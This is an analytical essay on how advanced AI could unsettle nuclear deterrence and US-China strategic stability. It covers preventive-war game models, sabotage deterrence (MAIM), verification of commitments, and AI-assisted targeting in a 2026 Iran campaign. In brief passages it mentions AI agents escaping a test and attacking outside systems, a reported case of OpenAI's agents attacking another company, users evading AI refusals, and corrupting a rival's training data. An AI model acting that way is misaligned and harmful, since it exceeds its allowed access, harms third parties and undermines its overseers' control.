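Some advances would be easier to hide than others. A country can't conceal thousands of new interceptors or a fleet of underwater drones, so its rivals would probably have years to react. But it could secretly develop software that gets much more information out of existing satellite images. A rival might not discover that its launchers had become easier to find, and it would then have no reason to build more decoys.

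Winter-Levy replies that the usual delays in military adoption would still apply. They would probably be longer for a nuclear strike than for any other use of AI. But he doesn't claim to know how long they would last, and a state that had already automated much of its planning might move faster than past governments.

The danger also varies by rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes China as hard to disarm even though it has only about 600 warheads, because its own AI industry could help it improve its arsenal. Russia has far more warheads but little ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its position will weaken over time. Smaller nuclear powers are the easiest to disarm because they have fewer weapons and fewer ways to deliver them. On this view, an arsenal mainly gives a state time, which is useful only if the state can catch up.

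This forecast may underestimate simple weapons. Russia could keep its current submarines and missiles working without advanced AI, and the United States would still have to find almost all of them. The essay predicts that Russia will lose through economic decline and political collapse rather than a nuclear strike. But North Korea has survived decades of poverty and isolation, so economic decline alone may not be enough to defeat Russia.

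### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not use this monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union or dictate terms to it. The Soviets rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in 1948 they blockaded West Berlin. President Harry Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but he supplied the city by air rather than attack.

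Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate such an attack, and did not want another war or a reputation as aggressors. He concludes that a state with a decisive weapon may choose not to use it.

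The comparison only partly supports this conclusion, because the American advantage was smaller than "monopoly" suggests. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. These bombs could have destroyed Soviet cities, but probably could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. American leaders may have held back partly because they doubted that an attack would win the war. Their moral objections to the weapon were not absolute, since they had used two atomic bombs against Japan, which could not respond in kind. A state whose AI really could disarm its rival would be much more tempted to attack.

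American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one that August. The Modern War Institute article describes how British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the test, yet some senior officials still refused to believe that the monopoly had ended. A new AI system would leave no such particles, so a government might not know when its own advantage had begun or when a rival had caught up. That uncertainty could make it hesitate, but it might feel forced to act at once if it believed its lead was about to end.

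A state could also benefit from a disarming capability without using it. Pimpale thinks a credible threat to win almost any war would give that state enormous bargaining power. Stalin resisted American pressure during the American nuclear monopoly, but this is weak evidence against Pimpale's view because the United States had few bombs then and no way to disarm him.

### Why fear alone can cause a nuclear crisis

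The fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if the strike would never work. Suppose American planners know that their best attack would fail and don't intend to try it. Chinese leaders, who can't read those plans, see new satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, and may conclude that they could lose their arsenal in a single night. If they wait for proof, they may have no time left to respond.

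For states that fear losing their nuclear weapons, the safest response might be to build more warheads and hide them better. They could also adopt *launch on warning*, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed, or let local commanders fire without orders. These last two measures make retaliation more certain but increase the danger of a launch by mistake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such states move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. They might then start a war over a false alarm that a government confident its weapons would survive could wait out.

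This kind of fear existed long before modern AI. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) mentions VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence officers abroad also looked for signs of such an attack, though the United States was not preparing one. Stronger states can have this fear too. The same paper cites Lowther and McGiffin, two American analysts who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based automatic response because new missiles were leaving less time to react. Very few scholars agree with them.

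Goldstein and Salib describe even more extreme responses. A state could build a "dead hand" that launches its arsenal unless someone regularly tells it not to. It could also threaten to damage the global climate by exploding a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which missile defences could not prevent. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Some frightened states might instead try to sabotage the leading state's AI projects.

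Horowitz thinks a state's confidence in its second-strike forces will strongly influence how it uses AI. A government that is sure it can retaliate has little to gain from handing nuclear decisions to an unreliable machine, while one that fears losing its arsenal may accept more risk in return for speed. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted by automation than the United States, and he sees Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons as consistent with this. He admits there isn't yet enough evidence to test the idea. If he is right, American progress in finding submarines and launchers could push other countries to automate their nuclear forces, making those forces more dangerous to the United States even if it never came close to disarming them.

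People's beliefs about AI matter as well as its real abilities. Horowitz argues that users often overrate a new technology at first, then trust it too little after accidents and disappointments, and only later judge it accurately. The early period could be especially dangerous, because a leader who overrated AI surveillance might take more chances in a crisis, while a rival who overrated it might fire first for fear of losing everything. According to the Modern War Institute article, uncertainty could also make a first strike less likely, because a government that distrusts its own information has less reason to risk one.

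Governments could reduce some of this fear without giving up much. Lalwani wants them to check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, keep talking to their rivals and be careful about claims that AI will produce a "wonder weapon". Limits on satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research would do more, but Pimpale thinks the leading state would have no reason to accept them. He may be too pessimistic, since the leader would also be safer if its rivals did not put their missiles on hair-trigger alert. Horowitz suggests an agreement to keep people in control of nuclear launch decisions, but warns that the states least sure of their ability to retaliate may be the least willing to sign it, because an automatic response could be the protection they most want.

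## Whether a rival would attack first and whether it can be reassured

A state that feared for its nuclear weapons could hide them or automate their launch. It could also attack the leading state's AI programme before anyone used that programme to disarm it. Such an attack can make sense even for a government that believes its rival's present leaders are peaceful.

### Why a declining state may fight

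War is wasteful, so two governments should usually prefer a bargain that gives each about what it could expect to win by fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon described several reasons they sometimes fail to reach one, including a *commitment problem*. A state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms now, but it will later be able to demand terms that favor it more, and no higher authority can hold it to its promise. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

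Robert Powell developed this argument in 2006. Patell and Guest cite his work as the standard demonstration that a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information about each other. Better spying would not solve the problem, nor would a sincere promise from today's leaders, because their successors could break it. Historians often cite Germany in 1914, where some generals wanted war soon because they expected a rearming Russia to overtake Germany within about three years.

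### A worked case

Suppose a leading state and its rival divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods, and each now holds half. After the first period, the leader's AI may shift the balance and leave the rival with only 0.1 per period. By going to war at once, the rival can prevent the shift and keep its half in all ten periods, but it loses 0.5 in the fighting. War therefore gives the rival a total of 10 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

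If the shift is certain, the most the leader can offer is the whole prize in the first period. The rival would then receive 1, followed by 0.1 in each of the next nine periods, for a total of 1.9, so it does better by attacking. An equal division in all ten periods would give the rival 5 and avoid the war, but the leader can't credibly promise to keep dividing the prize equally once it is stronger.

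If the shift has only a 20 percent chance of happening, peace can give the rival as much as 1 + 9 × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 4.78, which is more than it would expect from war. With an equal division in the first period, the rival would expect only 4.28, which is less than from war, so the leader must concede at least 0.72 of that period's prize.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

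| What the rival expects | Most that peace can yield | What war yields | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain and permanent shift | 1.9 | 4.5 | War |
| A 20% chance of a permanent shift | 4.78 | 4.5 | Peace |
| A certain shift that lasts three periods | 4.3 | 4.5 | War |
| A certain shift that lasts two periods | 4.7 | 4.5 | Peace |
| A certain and permanent shift, but an attack has only a 25% chance of preventing it | 1.9 | 1.8 | Peace |
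| A certain and permanent shift, but war costs 4 | 1.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

With the original costs, the rival should attack if it estimates the chance of a permanent shift at more than about 28 percent. If Chinese leaders put the chance at 50 percent, they have a reason to attack even if American AI could never have produced a decisive advantage. They will stay at peace if they put it at 5 percent, even if the advantage is about to arrive.

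That estimate combines several uncertain beliefs. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If each claim independently had a 60 percent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be about 22 percent. A government could therefore think each claim more likely than not and still have room for a peaceful bargain.

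The numbers are only illustrations. A government that expected to be overthrown might consider the loss much worse than 0.4 per period, which would make it more willing to fight. A nuclear war could do more damage than the entire prize is worth, so the prospect of one would make a government far less willing.

### When an attack would look worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, built a framework of four variables that affect the risk of a preventive attack. Each has a counterpart in the worked case:

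- The expected shift in power, including its size, speed and duration.
- How well an attack, or some other preventive measure, would work.
- What that measure would cost.
- Whether conflict looks inevitable, either because the rival will attack or because it will make excessive demands once it is stronger. The worked case assumes the worst about this by having the leader cut its rival's share to 0.1.

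They find that the risk of a rival attacking first is greater if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and greatest if leaders also expect these changes to come quickly and the first state to keep its advantage. The risk falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a state that is behind can hope to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash nevertheless consider war unlikely in absolute terms, and they conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. RAND's published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. The United States might therefore be the attacker, bombing Chinese data centres to remain the only country with AGI. A state that already had AGI would know what AGI could do and might expect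 to lose less in an attack because of it, whereas a state without AGI would have to start a war against a powerful opponent based on a forecast.

The history of nuclear weapons supports the low estimate. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. But they did not expect a Chinese bomb to end America's ability to deter an attack, and a government that expected this of a rival's AI would have more to lose by waiting.

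Weisiger thinks preventive war over AGI should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers share his view that AGI won't bring easy victories, but governments may listen to people who disagree with him. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in the newsletter *Import AI 430* that advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI may become could help leaders prepare for it, but could also persuade them that they can't let a rival get it first. He thinks future conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders come to believe in AGI.

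*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on whether faster progress would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states don't know how close their rivals are to AGI, so a quick, open race might be safer than a slow, secretive one. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Burdette and Demelash's framework also counts against Kreps's view, since leaders who expect a sudden shift have less time to find an alternative to attacking first. Her argument is more persuasive if the race is open, but the belief that the winner will dominate gives each side a strong reason to hide its progress.

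### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which any state that bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

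One argument is that a rival has reason to act whether or not the leading state can control its superintelligence. The leader may dominate everyone else if it keeps control, and the AI may threaten everyone's survival if it doesn't. AI projects depend on large data centres, power supplies and many employees, so rivals have plenty of ways to interfere.

A rival could threaten to escalate against the leading state's AI project. It might begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt the training data or model so that the finished AI performs badly. If this failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling system or power supply. Bombing would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. A leading state that expected this escalation would do better to negotiate a slower pace than to race ahead and lose its investment.

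Hendrycks and colleagues think that states are already in something like MAIM and that governments should make it more stable. To that end, they want states to explain how they would escalate, and developers to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also suggest inspections by AI systems that could confirm compliance without revealing secrets.

Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, estimates how likely MAIM is to slow AI down in practice. He sees about a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attacks. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 percent. Delaney notes that the estimates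 partly depend on one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American and Chinese choices as a game. In its simplest version, the two countries would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI. The model supports the prediction that states will be tempted to sabotage each other. However, its starting assumptions are less hopeful than those of Katzke and Futerman, who think each side would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

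### Where the threat of sabotage could fail

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised MAIM soon after its publication. Mazarr repeated and extended their objections in a later essay for RAND.

A rival may have no obvious point at which to attack, because AI improves through many small steps, whereas a nuclear missile launch is a distinct event. The leading state could add a little computing power each month and never give its rival a clear reason to act. For example, nobody could name the day on which faster AI development at Anthropic became a threat to China.

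Delaney's analysis collects replies to this and other objections, partly from an answer to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One reply is that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot them down, yet it would probably intrude more often if it were sure nobody would shoot. Small acts of sabotage could also show the leader where its rival's limits are before either side uses missiles. This is a good answer for gradual progress that both sides can observe, but a weaker one for progress inside a data centre, where the rival may not know that anyone has crossed its limit.

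Poor visibility into a rival's progress is therefore a more serious problem. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. Delaney expects China to follow American projects closely, because it has capable spies and American companies have weak security. He also thinks an intelligence explosion would probably take months or years, which would give China time to notice. But many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so the government might have good information and still misjudge it.

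MAIM also gives states a reason to leave their AI projects exposed. Delaney lists two policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race: keeping data centres in remote places, and not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and stop it without bombs. Weaker security would also help criminals and terrorists steal dangerous models. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep such models away from terrorists, so they would need security that stops weak intruders but not the most capable states.

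The danger of escalation is hardest to judge because the attacks least likely to start a war may also do the least to delay a rival's AI. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Firing a few missiles might start a war and still delay the rival's AI very little. Cyberattacks are less likely to start a war because states already carry them out against each other, but the target could repair the damage or move the work elsewhere.

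Sabotage could still be attractive if the attacker loses little by it. In the worked case, an attack with a 25 percent chance of success yields 1.8 if the attacker loses 0.5 by carrying it out, slightly less than peace. A cyberattack with the same chance of success yields 2.2 if the attacker loses only 0.1, which makes it a better choice than peace. Governments that would never bomb a data centre may therefore still try to corrupt a training run. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that hidden attacks of this kind are also hard to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish.

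Mazarr's most fundamental objection is that MAIM is based on a mistaken view of what kept the Cold War stable, which was each superpower's ability to retaliate. MAIM instead depends on each side being ready to attack first, and it rewards any state that reaches superintelligence quickly enough to block the attack. Mazarr and his colleagues expect both sides to watch each other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

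Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. If they are right, threats would exist with or without an official doctrine, and clearer signals might make them less dangerous. But this is a weak argument for making the threats stronger, because a government that can be reassured has no need to prepare an attack.

### How far the United States could bind itself

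Patell and Guest think Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of building trust through credible commitments.

In Patell and Guest's model, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if the government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it could gain. In their worked example, a leader that used its advantage would gain 0.4 in each of nine periods, or 3.6 in total. Damage to its reputation worth 1 would not stop it, but a penalty of 4 would. If AI made each later prize ten times as valuable, the gain would rise to 36 and a penalty of 4 would no longer be enough. They call this the *power shift problem*.

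The *type shift problem* is that a state's intentions can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or an official who had modest aims when his power was limited may change his mind once he can get whatever he wants. Appointing people with a record of restraint provides some evidence of present intentions, but no official has a record of behaving well with a decisive strategic advantage.

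These problems make some familiar signals useless. A government that mobilises troops shows that it cares enough about a dispute to pay for the mobilisation. But an American government could not show that it was peaceful by spending a great deal of money, because an aggressive government would be just as willing to spend it. The aggressive government has even more to gain from being left alone until it is strong enough to attack.

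A public promise is more reassuring than a private one because a leader who breaks it risks being punished. That risk may be small, though. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it, and other governments might no longer be able to punish the United States.

Congress could make a sudden change of policy harder by passing laws that give it a say before any first strike and tighten its oversight of secret operations. At present, a president can limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. The laws would have to be worded to cover AI-enabled strikes, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. New rules could also alarm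 China, which might take them as a sign that the United States already had the weapons they covered.

Patell and Guest use *foreclosure guarantee* for a step that would make an attack on another country's survival extremely difficult or impossible. One version is to train AI systems to refuse to help with such an attack. Developers would first have to make AI refuse reliably, since users still find ways around today's restrictions. The guarantee would also have to cover every later system that the AI helped build. Even then, the AI might invent a sensor for ocean research that someone else could use to find submarines.

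They also sketch more speculative mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How it would work | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The United States keeps many AI chips in a country that it doesn't control. It uses them remotely and loses them if it breaks its promise. | It could take the chips back by force, or become so rich that losing them hardly matters. |
| Active shields | Weapons have built-in limits, so that they fire only after an enemy attack or only within certain borders. | Either side might deceive the sensors, and the United States might secretly build weapons without the limits. |
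| Automatic degradation | If sensors detect an American first strike, the system cuts power to important military data centres. | A false alarm could disable American defences, and new systems might not have the switch. |

Border limits are the most practical of these, because a weapon can determine its location more easily than who started a war. No American government would accept most of the others today, as Patell and Guest admit. Accepting them would give a machine or a foreign country some power over American defence.

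They are more hopeful about partial reassurance. Suppose Chinese leaders see an 80 percent chance that the United States will gain a lasting decisive advantage and a 50 percent chance that, if it did, it would use that advantage to threaten their survival. The combined risk is 40 percent, which is high enough for China to attack in the worked case. If treaties, laws and restrictions on AI models reduced the second figure to 30 percent, the combined risk would fall to 24 percent, and a bargain would become possible. The measures would not need to convince China completely, or to last forever if China expected to catch up.

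This is a sound argument for modest measures, but it is strongest when the danger is uncertain. As the United States came closer to a decisive advantage, it would need to offer more reassurance and give up more to do so.

### Making an attack less useful

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy would prepare the United States to withstand a rival's AGI without trying to slow the race. It would also reduce the rewards for attacking first. As in the Cold War, the hope is that a state confident of surviving an attack will feel less pressure to launch one.

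For the AI industry, resilience means replacing a few essential data centres with many protected ones that can take over from each other. In the worked case, an attack that is certain to succeed yields 4.5. If protection cuts the chance of success to 25 percent, the attack yields 1.8 and is no longer worthwhile.

But protection does not relieve the rival's fear. In that example, the rival stays at peace only because its alternatives are poor, and it will keep looking for a better way to attack. It may also suspect that the leader is protecting its data centres to race more safely. Delaney recommends the same protection to people who prefer America to race. Building the protection would take years, and the risk of an attack would be greatest if the rival saw its chance disappearing.

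Resilience in the rival country may be better for peace. Suppose China could prepare well enough to keep 0.4 of the prize after the shift instead of 0.1. Peace would then yield China up to 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, more than war would, even if the shift is certain. The United States would give up some influence over China but would be less likely to be attacked. The United States could accept this trade if it mainly wanted to avoid a catastrophic war, but hardly if it wanted dominance.

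Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but he doubts that promises alone would be enough, because neither government trusts the other. He also wants both countries to improve their intelligence about AI and to protect their societies against AI-assisted terrorism and accidents. The United States would also keep investing so that it never fell far behind.

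He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with new discoveries still needing years of testing and production, and his plan depends on this. METR's study of Anthropic, published after he wrote, makes it riskier to assume that both sides will have years to adjust. It doesn't refute him, because faster AI research doesn't necessarily produce weapons quickly.

### Verification through hardware

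Promises would reassure rivals more if rivals could check them. AI systems are easy to copy and hard to inspect, but training the most capable ones takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. *Hardware-enabled guarantees* would use those chips to enforce an agreement. A protected component attached to each chip would check whether each job followed the agreed rules and block any that did not.

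China would need to know that the AI systems it could see followed the rules and that the United States had no secret systems. The second is harder because it would require tracking nearly all large stocks of chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology for flexible guarantees of this kind could take several years to develop. Existing chips would not have it unless engineers could retrofit them.

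Better training methods would make hidden chips more dangerous over time. Suppose an agreement prohibits any training run that needs 100,000 chips. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a secret project could get the same result with about 33,000 chips after one year and 11,000 after two. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller stocks of chips, or hope that any secret project was still too far behind the legal ones to matter.

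Each side would also have to trust the component. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia said the chips had no backdoors. If China suspects backdoors in ordinary commercial chips from the United States, it's unlikely to accept a monitoring device that the United States designed alone. A joint design might be more acceptable, but engineers from both countries would have to examine it without learning how to defeat it.

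Because military and civilian AI are so alike, inspectors could hardly check one without seeing secrets about the other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, therefore propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. Such a cartel could make limits on military AI easier to check, but it would not detect a civilian system that had become able to design weapons.

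### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addressed one of the dangers of automated retaliation, but it gave neither side a way to check the other's systems.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange no later than November.

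A reporting channel could prevent a war that starts because one state mistakes an AI accident for a deliberate attack. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think it was the first step in a larger attack. A quick explanation from Washington, with technical details that China could check, might persuade them to wait. Something similar had already happened two months before the summit, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems.

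The channel does much less to reduce the fear of a lasting shift in power. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" is close to the belief that Burdette and Demelash associate with the highest risk of attack. A Chinese leader who believed him would want limits or inspections, and the September announcement provided for neither. Governments can also stop talking when they most need to. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory.

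## What AI-assisted targeting has achieved in war

Most of the arguments so far concern AI that nobody has built, but American planners used existing AI when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran is much further behind the United States in AI than China is, so the war is the best test yet of whether a large lead in AI brings victory.

### How the Maven Smart System produces a target

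The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had more drone footage than they could watch. According to Newsmax, they were searching it frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment. Google, the first AI contractor, left the project after more than 3,000 of its employees protested in 2018, and the American data company Palantir later took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that now covers most of the process from detection to attack:

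1. It gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces in one program.
2. Computer vision, or software that recognises objects in images, marks vehicles, buildings and people that might be targets.
3. The system combines these detections with existing intelligence records, and planners use it to rank the possible targets.
4. For a chosen target, it compares the available aircraft and weapons and offers a commander several options.
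5. The commander decides whether and when to attack.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude added to Maven. Staff could use it to ask Maven questions in ordinary language. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a former naval intelligence officer, says that Maven's algorithms find potential targets, while Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. The New York Times (2026) also reported that Claude does not create targets directly. But the Washington Post, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, cited sources who said that "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets" and that it supplied their coordinates. The Decoder credits Claude with about 1,000 suggestions on the first day.

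Most of these accounts are compatible if Maven found the sites and Claude helped put them in order. The Decoder's figure is close to the total targets struck that day, so The Decoder may have attributed the whole system's work to Claude.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, said that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports his statement and adds that nothing published so far shows an AI system choosing a target on its own.

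### How fast the campaign went

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a November analysis by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, puts the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the campaign reached 13,000 within a month. The 38-day total averages about 340 targets a day, which fits a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Israel carried out more than 10,800 attacks of its own, according to Digi24's *Cele trei fronturi ale războiului împotriva Iranului*, which summarises reporting by The Times of London.

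The first day's total is a poor measure of how quickly Maven can find new targets, because planners had worked on the opening list before the war. Cooper's statement that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds is better evidence of speed, though he did not say how much checking that time included. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that intelligence about threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit and now takes two or three seconds, which makes American crews safer. Both officers were describing their own forces' success.

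The widely repeated claim that Maven lets about 20 people do the targeting work of about 2,000 predates the war. Emelia Probasco of CSET reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven in exercises to match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly a hundredth of the staff. The comparison does not show how many people prepared the strikes on Iran. It also measures only how many targets a team can process, so a team of 20 could match the older cell's output while doing far fewer checks.

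### What the strikes achieved politically

O'Connor concluded in Newsweek on 26 November that the United States had still not achieved a decisive outcome, almost nine months after the first strikes. Those strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him, and Iran kept attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran on 17 June, according to the Hoover Institution's *Why the Iran War Failed* (2026). Both agreements broke down, and the two countries returned to occasional strikes while the American navy blockaded Iran's ports.

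Newsweek's *Trump's "status quo" with Iran is an admission of defeat* (2026) reports that commercial traffic through the strait in early November was roughly 65 percent below its pre-war level. CENTCOM instead cites the more than 4,000 merchant ships that have passed through under American protection. In an interview that aired on 8 November, Trump said, "That war has been won." Three weeks later, American forces destroyed an Iranian drone boat that they believed was about to lay mines, as The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Victory Claim Blown Apart in Dramatic New Strike* reports.

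Some analysts think the United States came out ahead. Cooper said it had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued in June that it had "won on points" by damaging Iran's nuclear programme, armed forces, arms industry and leadership. Drezner (2026), in *Did the U.S. Actually Win the Iran War?*, replies that Trump's stated goals included changing Iran's regime and destroying its missile industry, neither of which happened. He also denies that the campaign damaged the nuclear programme at all, whereas The Times reported serious damage to nuclear sites. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because the American government blocked publication of satellite images taken between mid-March and the ceasefire.

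In *İran kazandı*, the Turkish columnist Altınok (2026) calls Iran the winner because its government survived and kept most of its missiles and underground nuclear facilities. This is a low bar for victory, since he also describes severe damage to Iran's economy and infrastructure. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War* argues that Iran is losing the longer contest, but it also calls a final American victory "unattainable". Both sides therefore accept that thousands of accurate strikes did not let the United States dictate the outcome.

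Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for progress towards victory. Maven could help them hit more targets, but it was not designed to judge whether doing so would make Iran give in. In July, Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon that his forces had largely run out of identified targets in Iran, according to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article. Processing targets faster could then achieve little.

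Iran's remaining weapons were also well suited to deterring shipping. A navy keeping a strait open has to protect nearly every ship, while its opponent only has to hit enough of them to frighten the rest away. If American strikes had destroyed 95 percent of a fleet of 400 small mine-laying boats, the remaining 20 might still have deterred many shipowners.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In early April, the local prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 dead. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. Bloomberg, the main public source on the Pentagon's investigation, counts at least 123 children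 among more than 150 dead.

Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. In March, however, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that at least 168 people had been killed, including adults. Some of the disagreement may come from reporters applying the same number to different groups.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall separated the two by 2016, and satellite images showed a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Other staff reviewed the building in later years, but nobody updated the database, which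 still listed it as a military site in 2026.

Within two weeks of the strike, American investigators reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited that finding as evidence that the military had not taken all feasible precautions.

Later reports describe several chances to catch the mistake. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's account, planners had used Maven to do hours of work on target lists in minutes. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, an example of automation bias. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

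CNN's sources described a different failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which staff repeatedly ignored for the sake of "expediency". Staff may have trusted software too much in one place and disregarded its warnings in another. In both cases, they were preparing a very large attack under great time pressure.

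Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who largely agreed. But after the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. One person familiar with the feature told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. Palantir could apparently have offered such a check before the war, which would have given planners more reason to rely on Maven.

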